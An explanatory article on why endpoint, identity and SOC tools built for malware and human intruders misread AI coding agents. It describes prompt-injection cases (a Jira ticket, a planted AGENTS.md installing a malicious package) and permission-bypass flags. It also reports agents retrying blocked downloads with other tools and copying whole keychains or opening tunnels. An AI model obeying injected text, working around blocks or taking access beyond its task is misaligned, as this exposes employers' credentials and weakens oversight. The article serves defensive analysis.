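# AI agents and enterprise security defence: why tools built for malware and human intruders fall short, and what detection and response need

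## What endpoint, malware and identity products were built to detect

Enterprise security defence means keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers, accounts and data, and finding and removing those who get in. Practitioners call the people and tools that do this the blue team, after military exercises in which a red team plays the attacker. A blue team relies on commercial products that monitor laptops, servers and sign-ins and raise an alert when something resembles an attack. The security operations centre (SOC) team receives and investigates those alerts.

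AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. They have begun to run on employees' laptops, under the employees' own accounts. How well existing security products handle them depends on what evidence each product examines and what its designers expected an attack to look like.

One ordinary intrusion shows how the products differ. A caller posing as the IT help desk phishes an accounts employee, persuading her to type her password into a fake sign-in page and approve the confirmation prompt on her phone. The intruder signs in to her mailbox from another country. Then the caller talks her into starting Quick Assist, the remote-help program that comes with Windows, and takes control of her laptop. The intruder uses Windows' own tools, running commands in PowerShell and listing saved credentials with a utility called cmdkey. The intruder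 also puts a short script in the startup folder to reopen the connection after a reboot, and finally copies files from a shared drive to an outside Google Drive account.

### Antivirus software and its limits

The oldest of these products, antivirus software, examines files. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise harm the victim's security. In the basic method the guide describes, antivirus software scans each file as a user downloads, opens or runs it, and scans the whole disk on a schedule. It compares the files with signatures, which are characteristics of known malware, and cleans, isolates or deletes any file that matches.

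Signature detection is highly effective against malware that analysts have already studied. It is much less effective against new variants, and NIST described cheap toolkits that let an unskilled attacker produce a different variant for every victim. A signature taken from one victim's copy may then fail to detect the next victim's.

In the accounts-department case, antivirus software has almost nothing to detect. Quick Assist, PowerShell and cmdkey are genuine Microsoft programs, and the only new file is a script of a few lines that matches no known malware. Security people call this use of built-in tools "living off the land". CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, explains why it appeals to attackers. Built-in tools are already on the machine, carry digital signatures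 that defenders trust, and save attackers from having to develop their own.

According to the security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 51% of the company's detections in 2020 involved no malware, and the share rose every year to 82% in 2025. CrowdStrike describes intruders who instead use valid credentials, trusted sign-in procedures and approved connections between cloud services. The figures cover only what one vendor detected, so they can't show how many intrusions went unnoticed, and CrowdStrike sells the kind of product that the trend favours. But the government agencies behind the CISA guidance reached a similar view from their own incident responses and test attacks. As more attackers stopped bringing files that a scanner could recognise, vendors had to look at what programs did.

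### Behavioural rules on the endpoint

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on a laptop or server that records processes, files and connections, and blocks or reports suspicious activity. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes how one commercial product, Broadcom's Carbon Black, does this. A sensor on each machine continuously sends events to the vendor's servers, where a rule engine compares them with behavioural rules. These rules match what a program does, regardless of which program it is. When a rule fires, the system stores an alert for an analyst. If the vendor already knows the process is malicious, the sensor also terminates it.

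One rule in *Carbon Filter* raises an alert if anything modifies the scripts that a Linux or macOS machine runs at startup. The rule depends only on the altered state of the machine, so an attacker cannot avoid the alert by using a different tool or by obtaining permission to change the file in a different way. Rules that match the text of a command are easier to evade. CISA gives the example of ntdsutil, a Windows administration tool that attackers use to copy an organisation's account database. The command still works when the attacker shortens "activate instance" to "ac i", but a rule written for the long form won't match the short form.

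Vendors write rules like these because there are too many events to apply a machine-learning model to each one. A single organisation's machines can produce trillions of events a day, and Oliver and colleagues report about 1,500 events for every alert. EDR products also keep the process tree, a record of which program started which, so an analyst can trace a PowerShell command back to whatever launched it.

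A Windows counterpart of the startup rule would catch the intruder's script in the startup folder, and another rule might flag the listing of saved credentials. Neither event proves an intrusion, because installers also write to the startup folder and administrators also check stored credentials. CISA found that vendors sometimes assume built-in tools are safe, and that administrators ask for standing exceptions because they worry that EDR will block their work. CISA's own test attackers often found that PsExec, a tool for running commands on other machines, had overly broad exceptions because administrators use it every day.

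### ATT&CK, the shared vocabulary

Behavioural rules need names that vendors and analysts share, and most take them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces it to a research project on whether endpoint telemetry, the records of activity that security products collect, could reveal intruders already inside a Windows network. In the catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's goal, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way of reaching it, such as dumping credentials from the operating system. A procedure is a specific implementation that someone has used, such as PowerShell code that reads the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.

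The October 2026 release has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, by the count in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). (An older tactic, Defense Evasion, disappeared in April 2026, when MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Some products still use the old label.)

MITRE describes each of the 15 tactics as something "the adversary is trying to" do. Persistence means trying to keep a foothold, and Credential Access means trying to steal account names and passwords. Telemetry records actions but not motives. It might show that PowerShell wrote a file to the startup folder at a certain time. Labelling this Persistence adds an adversary and a purpose. For most of the catalogue's history that was a reasonable guess, because few other things on an employee's laptop behaved that way.

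### Sign-ins and user habits

Endpoint products can't help when an intruder signs in to a cloud mailbox from a machine the company doesn't own. Identity protection covers these sign-ins. Its best-known part is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a prompt on the user's phone. A risk engine also scores each sign-in. Microsoft defines sign-in risk in its Entra ID Protection service as the probability that the request didn't come from the account's authorised owner. A company can set a policy that requires MFA again, or a new password, when the score is high enough.

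The score draws on several kinds of evidence, which Microsoft lists one by one:

- Two sign-ins from places too far apart for the time between them count as impossible travel. A related check for atypical travel first learns a new user's pattern, for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first.
- A sign-in with an unfamiliar device, browser, network or location raises the risk, after a learning period of at least five days.
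- The token that keeps a user signed in may turn up in an unexpected place, which suggests that someone copied it.
- A user may reject an MFA prompt and report it. A prompt that the user did not initiate might mean that someone else has the password.

The foreign sign-in to the accounts employee's mailbox would probably trigger the check for unfamiliar properties at once and the travel check later, because results that Microsoft calculates after the sign-in can take up to 48 hours to reach its reports. MFA alone would not have stopped the sign-in, because she approved the prompt. Microsoft has a separate check for such approvals, which compares the location of the device requesting access with that of the phone granting it. All of these checks become ineffective once the intruder moves to Quick Assist, because every action then comes from the employee's own laptop, in her usual location,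 within a session she opened.

The remaining question is whether she normally behaves like this. Products that check this, usually called user and entity behaviour analytics, build a baseline of normal activity for each account. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes profiles built from an organisation's logs. Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics* explains that the software compares an action with the user's own history, with colleagues in similar roles and with the whole organisation, and notes whether the place, device, time or frequency is unusual. A bulk copy from the shared drive could stand out. But Microsoft's alert for mass file access fires only if the number of files is unusual for that user and the files may be sensitive, so the same copying might not trigger it for someone who handles hundreds of invoices at the end of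 each month.

CISA recommends baselines of normal activity as one of the better defences against attackers who use a system's built-in tools, but reports that many of the organisations its red teams broke into had no baselines.

### The alert queue

By this point the intrusion has left traces in at least three products: a risky sign-in, a file in the startup folder, and an unusual number of file reads. None of these proves an attack on its own. A central log system, known as SIEM (security information and event management), gathers the alerts, but *After the Breach* (2024) notes that analysts often still have to piece them together to work out how the attack unfolded.

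Analysts have little time to investigate each alert. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is between two and ten people, and that 85% of respondents name endpoint alerts as their main trigger for action. In a Ponemon Institute survey described in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. That is roughly 230 investigations per person per day if all seven worked every day, so many of them must be very brief. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) puts the uninvestigated share lower, at nearly half. It also calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. Companies that sell AI tools for SOCs paid for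 both 2026 publications and have an interest in the problem looking large. But Oliver and colleagues, writing from inside an EDR vendor, report far higher raw numbers in an extreme case, where one customer with tens of thousands of machines had between 38 and 82 million alerts a day over one week.

Most of these alerts are false, and vendors have found ways to filter many of them out. *Carbon Filter* groups alerts by the command line that started the process, which works because legitimate software runs nearly the same commands over and over. In tests on customer data, it removed 82% of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

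Intruders have become faster. CrowdStrike puts criminal intruders' average time to move from the first machine to another at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 98 in 2021. It also describes a real attack on a US law firm that resembles the accounts-department case. An employee granted the intruder access through Quick Assist. Within three minutes the intruder had downloaded a file-transfer program, found that the firewall blocked it, and opened Google Drive instead. Copying began about four minutes after the start. CrowdStrike's staff noticed before the copying finished, but a SOC that worked through its queue in order might not have.

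### The premise behind the products

These products examine different evidence, but they all assume that harmful activity comes either from foreign code that someone smuggled in or from a person, who may be an outsider with stolen access or an insider abusing their own. No vendor states this assumption outright, so it has to be inferred from how they define what they detect. For user accounts, it implies that if an account does something its owner did not knowingly do, someone else has probably taken it over.

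NIST's definition of malware covers foreign code. Microsoft's documentation covers account takeover, describing a travel alert as a sign that a different user may have the same credentials. Palo Alto Networks' *User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* (2024) says that the company's software alerts on behaviour that may indicate "a compromised account or malicious insider".

Ordinary automation has never fitted the premise perfectly. A backup job or a vulnerability scanner acts with nobody at the keyboard, and CISA says such systems flood analysts with suspicious-looking events unless someone sorts them out beforehand. The sorting is possible because a person wrote the steps in advance and the software repeats them, often under its own service account. Microsoft says the behaviour baselines in its Sentinel product now cover such accounts too. An odd action by a backup job therefore still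 points to a person who either changed the job or broke in.

### What an AI agent is, and where the premise fails

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, define an agent by three properties. It connects to a language model, over the internet or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser.

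Suppose an employee types "find out why the invoice export fails and fix it". The agent program sends that sentence to the model with a description of the available tools. The model's reply names an action, perhaps a command to run. The program runs the command on the laptop, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next action. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, by which point the agent may have run forty commands. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write and run code on a developer's machine this way, with the privileges of the person who started them.

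Many agents get additional tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The agent connects to MCP servers, which provide tools for tasks such as querying a database or reading a company's support tickets. An MCP server is often another program that the agent starts on the same laptop, and it also runs with the user's permissions.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats it as an instruction. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the system Uber uses to monitor its agents, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system. The agent instead reads the user's SSH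 keys, the files that let a laptop log in to servers, and makes a web request. An outsider could cause this by planting one sentence in the ticket.

Very little in that episode matches what these products were built to detect. The company had approved the agent, the tools were legitimate, and the attacker introduced no malware, only a sentence in a ticket, which antivirus software has no reason to examine. No person carried out the theft either, since the attacker never signed in and the employee only asked for a summary. Identity checks would find the right user on the right device in the right place. EDR would record a file read and a network connection but, as Li and colleagues point out, not the request that preceded them.

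Agents weaken the corollary about takeovers most, because it fails even when there is no attacker. The employee in the invoice example knowingly performed none of the forty commands. She delegated them, and it is difficult for a company to record what such a delegation permits. If activity that the user did not knowingly perform suggests a takeover, an agent doing its job properly constantly looks like one. Command-line filters like *Carbon Filter* may also work less well on agents than on older automation, since a model can compose a different command each time it faces the same problem.

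Vendors have started to adjust. Microsoft's risk reports now have a separate tab, still in preview, for agents with their own identities, and the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI. The older rules still work. A rule on the startup folder fires whether an intruder, an employee or an agent wrote the file, and the alert carries the same Persistence label each time. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) documents coding agents that set off such rules on customers' machines, mostly while doing what looks like ordinary work.

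## Why ordinary agent work sets off alarms for intruders

The intruder in the accounts department ran cmdkey to list the credentials Windows had saved on the laptop. In June 2026 Sophos recorded Claude Code running the same command on a customer's machine. A behavioural rule for credential listing fires on both, and the analyst who receives the alert has to judge separately whether the activity resembles an attack, whether it is risky, and whether it is an attack. It resembles an attack because intruders list credentials before they use them. It is risky whoever does it, because an agent adds the output of its commands to a conversation that goes to the model's provider, and a list of saved accounts is useful to anyone who obtains it. Whether it is an attack depends on who wanted the list and why, which the command line does not show.

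Analysts call an alert a benign trigger when a rule matched the behaviour it was written to detect, but someone had a legitimate reason for that behaviour. Coding agents are a new source of benign triggers, and some of what they do is dangerous even when the reason is legitimate.

### What Sophos' rules caught

Sophos published one week of Windows telemetry from its behavioural engine, limited to activity that began with an AI agent. It counted unique machines, so repeated attempts at a command on one laptop would count once. Among blocking rules, 56.2% of hits fell under ATT&CK's Credential Access tactic and 28.8% under Execution (running code). Another 4.1% came from a protection that blocked agents from running programs with low reputation scores. None of the blocked programs that Sophos examined appeared malicious.

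Sophos also has silent rules, which record an event without blocking it. Their mix was quite different, with 38.5% evasion, 34.0% command and control (the traffic through which an intruder directs a compromised machine) and 11.1% execution. Agents routinely make network calls and start other programs, which is enough to match many of these rules. Vendors normally block only behaviour dangerous enough to justify interrupting someone's work, so the blocking figures partly reflect Sophos' own choices and don't show that agents spend most of their time on credentials.

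Sophos did not say how many machines it counted, so the 56.2% could describe dozens of laptops or thousands. Readers also can't work out from it how often a typical agent sets off a rule. The sample is small, covering one week and one vendor's Windows customers. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the shift in its telemetry is not large yet.

The credential rule that fired most often, with 42.6% of the credential-access hits, detects a process decrypting a browser's saved credentials. Windows protects these with its Data Protection API, which ties the encryption to the employee's login. A program running as the employee can therefore have Windows decrypt them, as password-stealing malware does. In the case that Sophos traced, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills, one of which connects the agent to a browser. That skill started a chain of programs ending in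 PowerShell, which had Windows decrypt data and passed back the result, presumably to let the automated browser use sites where the employee was already logged in. Sophos calls this almost certainly benign but says the rule is right to fire. Anyone who obtains the decrypted data may be able to act as the employee, even if it was decrypted for a good reason.

Agents also react to being blocked in a way that analysts associate with people. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the genuine Python installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files. Sophos' software blocked it. One second later, Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched to another Windows tool, bitsadmin, which a different rule blocked. Sophos points out that switching tools after a block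 is what separates an active adversary from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely. Agents can therefore mislead analysts who are interpreting a sequence of events, as well as trigger individual rules.

Some hits involved nothing risky. One rule, more than five years old, detects an odd way of formatting text that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos has narrowed the rule. Other hits remained unexplained. For example, Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder under a name that suggested an application called EZConvert. Sophos blocked the attempt but could not confirm the script's purpose without seeing its contents.

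### What 73,000 alerts turned out to be

Sophos' percentages describe which rules fired, and leave open how many of the alerts mattered. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, tried to answer that with data from the customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 (0.43%) related to AI tools. Fishbein sorted those into three classes. Converted into approximate counts, the shares look like this:

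| Class | Definition | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure, but no compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 |

The 15 or so real attacks were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait. One cited a supposed contract with Anthropic to support a fraudulent payment request, and another invited the recipient to a fake Google Gemini advertising workspace. Fishbein found no compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. Developers at work or misfiring rules had triggered all the alerts with titles such as "AI agent running mimikatz" (a tool for extracting passwords from Windows memory).

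That zero is reassuring, but it covers only activity that set off an alert. A hijacked agent (a company's own agent following an attacker's instructions) would be missing from the data if it triggered no rule. If it did trigger one and its commands looked like development work, it could be among the 68,700. Fishbein doesn't explain how the investigators ruled this out, which would be difficult without a record of what the agent had read.

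The boundaries between the classes are also loose. Fishbein's discussion of real attacks includes a case in which Cursor used a well-known technique to copy a running process's memory, which can contain passwords. The agent had probably gone too far in a debugging task, with no attacker involved, which by Fishbein's own definitions makes it a security risk rather than a real attack. The smallest class has only about 15 alerts, so reclassifying a handful would change its share considerably.

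The genuine installer for Claude's desktop application set off an alert titled "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers, because the rule treated normal installer behaviour as ransomware. Codex set off an alert for a possible reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the machine, when it looked for a free network port on the developer's own laptop and started a Python script there. Severity labels were a poor guide. A single rule at one customer produced more than half of all alerts rated "critical", and it fired when a coding agent used Expand, a Windows program for unpacking files.

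Intezer's platform handled the alerts without human involvement. It classified 79.8% as benign, closed 81.7% automatically and escalated 5.4%, or about 3,900, to an analyst. It must therefore have closed at least about 1,400 alerts that it had not classified as benign. Fishbein doesn't say how many of the 4,200 genuine risks were escalated.

Fishbein reports growth of 685% between February and June 2026, nearly an eightfold increase, but calls it growth in AI's share of alerts in one place and growth in volume in another. The two would match only if the total number of alerts had stayed level. Fishbein also gives an 18-fold increase over six months. The figures may be compatible, since growth at about the same monthly rate gives a larger multiple over a longer period. But Fishbein limits the 685% to February through June because reporting was stable across regions in those months, and any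 six-month period includes at least one month outside that range. Some of the 18-fold rise could therefore come from changes in what Intezer collected. The 685% rise averages about 67% a month, which is fast, but slower than the monthly "doubling and tripling" in Fishbein's conclusion.

Intezer stands to gain from a growing number of alerts that are nearly all safe to close, but even its own figures show that the number is small so far. An organisation with 4,330 alerts a day, the average in the Ponemon survey, would get about 19 triggered by AI tools, and roughly one of those would be a genuine risk. That one is hard to find if the other 18 carry labels like "ransomware".

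### Agents that run without asking

Many of the real risks in Fishbein's data were coding agents running with a permission-bypass flag, which stops the agent from asking the user before it acts. Developers have reason to use the flag because it lets them start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that they can't do this in Claude Code's original default mode, where the agent asks for approval of every file write and shell command.

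Claude Code's version of the flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. It removes nearly all the prompts and safety checks. One of the few that remain is a prompt before the agent deletes the user's home directory. Anthropic warns that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection and says to use it only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines without internet access.

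The Codex equivalent, `--yolo`, removes more because it turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally runs in a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that blocks network access and allows writing only in the current project. A developer can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. OpenAI labels turning off both "not recommended".

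Fishbein found legitimate development work behind every sample of these flags that the investigators examined. The flag makes no difference as long as the agent does what the developer wants, but when the agent reads a malicious instruction or runs a malicious package, nobody gets a chance to refuse the action. A SOC that checks only whether an attack is under way will close the alert and leave the exposure in place.

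The same flags were also the largest single source of false positives, because they set off rules for different threats. One of those rules looks for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Only 37% of the AI-related alerts from this rule were benign, compared with 77% to 99% for the other noisy rules. The share was lower because the rule fired on agents started with `--yolo`, so its alerts found machines with a real weakness, even though they were labelled as the wrong threat.

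Other risks in the data were similar. An AI code editor used the employee's own account to start ngrok, a program that gives a service on a laptop a public internet address. On a Mac, an agent that needed one access token copied every secret in the keychain, the system's password store, into a temporary file. No attacker was directing either agent, but an outsider who found the public address or the file would have gained a great deal.

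A company can reduce both the noisy alerts and the danger by blocking the flags. Anthropic lets administrators disable bypass mode and recommends auto mode instead. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, a second model reviews most consequential actions before they run. By default, it blocks downloading and executing code, printing live credentials, and opening a tunnel from the laptop to the public internet. Anthropic says this doesn't guarantee safety, but unlike the usual way of dealing with noisy alerts, it leaves the security product's rules unchanged.

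### The cost of exempting agents

SOCs usually quiet these alarms with an exception that tells the EDR product to ignore anything claude.exe or cursor.exe starts. This stops most of the false alarms, but the product also ignores any malicious activity those programs start. CISA's red team found the same weakness with PsExec.

Making an exception for an agent is risky because every program it starts inherits the exception. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case that the company Forever Security reported that October. Forever found a text file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with that name as project instructions, and this one included an instruction to install function-color, a known malicious JavaScript package. Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and that similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code in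 its own tests. It could not determine how the file got into the folder.

With a blanket exception in place, the EDR product would have raised few alerts about this. The agent would have started a shell, which would have started a package installer, and the malicious package would have run as a descendant of an exempt program. The process tree would have looked much the same if the developer had asked for a harmless package.

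Leaving every rule as it is also causes problems. Fishbein argues that a SOC which treats each agent action as a possible intrusion will wear out its analysts and become less likely to notice an ngrok tunnel or a copied keychain. Rules that block actions also affect people outside the SOC. When Canale and Soulis designed a detector that sends notices to employees, they concluded that users would stop trusting it within a day if it interrupted every software build.

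Narrower exceptions are the obvious compromise, but each way of narrowing them has a different weakness. The Hacker News, in its account of Sophos' telemetry, suggests limiting a rule by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from, and only for execution noise such as repeated downloads. Forever's case would pass a check on the parent process. A check on the working folder doesn't help when the malicious instructions are in that folder. A check on site reputation would allow the Python installer in the Codex example, but public package registries have good reputations and still host malicious packages, so the check would have to cover the individual package. That might have worked in Forever's case, since function-color was already known to be malicious.

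The Hacker News takes the view that none of these conditions should apply to credentials, and Sophos likewise says that some rules should keep firing whether a human or an agent is responsible. The three judgements help identify those rules. Little is lost by narrowing a rule that fires only because the activity resembles an intruder's, as with the oddly formatted PowerShell. If the behaviour would be dangerous even with the best intentions, the alert is worth having whatever the analyst later concludes about the motive.

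Companies can still drop some credential alerts. Claude Code reads its own login token from the Mac keychain with a command that looks like theft, and its documentation describes this as expected behaviour. A company can safely exempt that one item while still alerting on a dump of the whole keychain. GStack is harder because the skill has to decrypt the browser's data to do its job. Keeping that rule breaks a tool that employees chose to install, and some of them will ask for an exception. Canale and Soulis argue that what matters about an agent is whether the company has authorised it. For GStack, someone has to decide whether an agent may use an employee's browser logins at all, and tuning the rule can't replace that decision.

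### A Mac with two explanations

Even well-tuned detection rules can leave a case unresolved. Elastic, which sells an EDR product, describes one such case on a developer's Mac in July 2026. For three days the machine had produced scattered alerts about VPN software, a Python script that contacted an outside server, and a rising number of programs started by AI tools. On 23 July a longer sequence followed under Claude Code.

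A shell the agent started polled a login page until it responded, then sent a username and password and retrieved a summary of figures labelled "spend". The page's address belonged to a free tunnelling service like ngrok. The session also opened a second tunnel, through Cloudflare, to a service on the Mac itself. Then it installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start a program automatically. They kept the tunnels open, and one checked every 60 seconds that everything was still running.

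Much of this fits an intrusion. Malware often contacts its operator in a loop like the one that polled the login page. Intruders also use tunnels to get around firewalls, and they use LaunchAgents to keep their access after a reboot. The script contained status messages in Russian, which might lead an analyst to suspect a foreign attacker. Elastic's software also flagged a copy of ngrok on the machine as malicious.

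The same telemetry fits a developer who built a dashboard for advertising costs and asked the agent to put it online and keep it there. The tunnelling services are ordinary tools that attackers also abuse. The login and the figures match an application running on the laptop, and a Russian-speaking developer would write messages in Russian. Elastic does not choose between the two explanations and recommends that analysts record both when the evidence supports both.

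Elastic also says the session used permission-bypass flags, giving `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` as an example, so that later steps needed fewer approvals. According to Anthropic's documentation, that flag only lets the user switch on bypass mode later. The flag alone therefore doesn't show that the agent ran unsupervised, and an analyst who assumed so could blame the agent for steps the developer had approved one by one.

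Elastic advises against closing such an alert automatically just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process tree. That seems right, because a SOC can act before it knows which explanation is true. Either way, a command line contained a plain-text password, and a service on a company laptop was open to the internet and set to stay open. The SOC should have the tunnels closed and the password changed, and it can ask the developer about the rest.

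No single rule covered the whole sequence. Separate rules caught the tunnel connections, the LaunchAgents and the search for running processes. Another rule recorded every program that an AI tool started, including harmless commands such as git status. Elastic treats that rule's hits as context that becomes important only when secrets, tunnels or persistence turn up nearby. An agent's involvement therefore doesn't raise an alarm by itself, nor does it excuse suspicious activity.

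### Whether EDR is blind to agents

Several vendors say instead that EDR can't see agents in the first place. Chris Corde, chief product officer of the security company SentinelOne, told CRN that agents' activities "sit inside these agent platforms", where traditional EDR can't observe them (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) argues that employees install agents, extensions and MCP servers themselves, and that these often operate outside the view of existing controls. SentinelOne had launched a product for monitoring agents the week before the interview, and Palo Alto Networks' article promotes one too. Sophos, which also sells endpoint protection, says that its existing rules are "working exactly as designed".

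Security tools can see much of what coding agents do when the agents run directly on a laptop, so the claim that the tools are blind is wrong if taken literally. Sophos recorded, to the second, when Codex switched download tools. Elastic reconstructed most of a four-stage sequence from process, file and network records. Corde himself tells CRN that products that watch only network traffic miss what an agent does to the file system, and that SentinelOne's advantage comes from combining its agent monitoring with its EDR software on the machine.

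A narrower version of the claim holds up better. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026), another product announcement, says that most AI use happens where traditional controls "can't see the prompt or the tool call". On the developer's Mac, for example, Elastic had the commands but not the request behind them, and that request would probably have shown which explanation was correct.

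EDR also can't monitor some agent activity at all. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office tasks. The *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that Cowork sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default, not on the customer's machines. In an older arrangement that some desktop users still have, commands and code run on the employee's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the host's security tools can't inspect. Anthropic tells companies that depend on endpoint visibility to consider this before adopting Cowork.

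Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* confirms that EDR can't see inside the virtual machine by default. It describes a rule that watches the machine's boot files, because an intruder who altered them could run code inside it. The rule can detect the tampering, since those files are on the host, but not what happens inside the machine afterwards.

Corde overstates this point when he describes Claude on an employee's device as a full virtual machine with the model effectively embedded in it. The model runs on remote servers. In a local Cowork session, only shell commands and code run in the virtual machine. The agent program runs on the host and reads and writes the employee's files there, so EDR should still be able to record those file operations.

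Palo Alto Networks warns of trusted tools being used in untrusted ways. It offers no measurements, but behavioural rules do handle this risk badly. An EDR sensor can record that an editor loaded an extension without establishing whether the extension is safe. Sophos is right that its rules still stop dangerous actions regardless of who starts them. But its article also reports that rules which once fired almost exclusively on malicious activity now fire on harmless agents, so an analyst can infer less from an alert than before.

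Some advice for making agents safer can also make them harder to monitor. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, to keep them away from credentials and make their activity easier to distinguish from the employee's. Anthropic asks for the same isolation before anyone uses bypass mode. Isolation limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the company may lose the telemetry that Sophos and Elastic relied on unless it puts a sensor inside the isolated environment or collects the agent's own logs.

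## How to tell an AI agent from other automation

An analyst who finds claude.exe or cursor.exe in a process tree knows that an agent was involved, even if its purpose is unclear. But many agents don't run under a recognizable name. A developer can write an agent in a few dozen lines of Python, and an EDR product will then record python.exe opening an encrypted connection and starting a command shell. A script that downloads and installs software packages can leave the same record.

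A company can apply its rules on agents only to the agents it has found. Behavioural detection, which vendors adopted to catch malware that signatures missed, can also help find software with no recognisable name. Canale and Soulis argue that it can't identify agents on its own, and they built and tested a detector that adds other evidence.

### The behavioural-twin argument

In this argument, everything a security product can observe about a running program is either identity or behaviour. Identity (ι, iota) is text that names a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a package, or the server at the other end of a connection. Behaviour (β, beta) is everything else, including which kinds of process started which others, what files they touched, and the number, timing and volume of their connections. Generic names like python.exe count as behaviour because they show what kind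 of program is running but not which product it is.

The reasoning has three premises:

1. Every running program p leaves a footprint x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).
2. A purely behavioural detector f bases its answer on β(p) alone.
3. For some agent a there is a program b that is not an agent, with β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Canale and Soulis call a and b behavioural twins.

Therefore, f(a) = f(b). If the detector flags both programs, b is a false alarm, and if it flags neither, it misses a. Tuning can't help, because the detector never receives the information that distinguishes them.

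An ordinary automation script can easily have the same processes and pattern of connections as an AI agent. For example, an agent might keep a connection open to a model's API, the interface through which programs call the model, and pass commands to a shell. An ordinary script could differ only in connecting to the address of a public package index instead of the model's.

Developers' machines run many programs that behave much like an AI agent, though exact matches may be rare in daily work. The command `npm install` downloads JavaScript packages over an encrypted connection and runs their setup scripts through a shell. The code editor VS Code keeps encrypted connections open while its built-in terminal runs shells.

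How close these are depends on how much of β the detector uses. A language model streams its reply in small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command when the reply ends. There is no reason to expect that rhythm from a package index. Canale and Soulis concede that a detector that measured this timing might separate real agents from real automation using behaviour alone. Programs that differ in timing are not twins, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The argument is therefore strongest against detectors that look only at the process tree and whether connections are present. Canale and Soulis leave detectors that use more of β to future work, and point out that a product on the laptop can usually read the name of the remote service directly, which is easier than inferring it.

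Identity alone isn't enough to tell an agent from a chat program either, because both may connect to the same model, but only the agent runs commands. Canale and Soulis therefore use identity to establish that a program connects to a model, and behaviour to establish that it acts on the machine.

### What different agents leave behind

The amount of identity available depends on how someone packaged the agent. Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows machine into six layers:

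- Software identity covers the program's file name, install path and verified publisher.
- Runtime structure covers its command line, its parent and child processes, and the settings it inherited.
- The network layer covers the services it connects to and the local ports on which it listens.
- Installation covers records of installed programs, editor extensions and packages.
- Configuration covers settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and variables that set the model's address.
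- History covers Windows' own traces of programs that ran, and the dates on an agent's history folders.

They also define nine classes of agent and supporting software, which leave evidence in different layers:

| Class | Examples | Layers without evidence of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI, Aider | None |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT's desktop application | None |
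| AI code editors | Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro | None |
| Agents inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | None |
| Local model runtimes | Ollama, LM Studio | None |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Network |
| Frameworks and developer kits | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Software identity, history |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | Software identity, installation, history |
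| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, relays, automated browsers | History |

The gap for browsers is deliberate because Canale and Soulis leave web traffic to the company's proxy. The classes also overlap. For example, Claude Code can run inside VS Code and start its own MCP servers.

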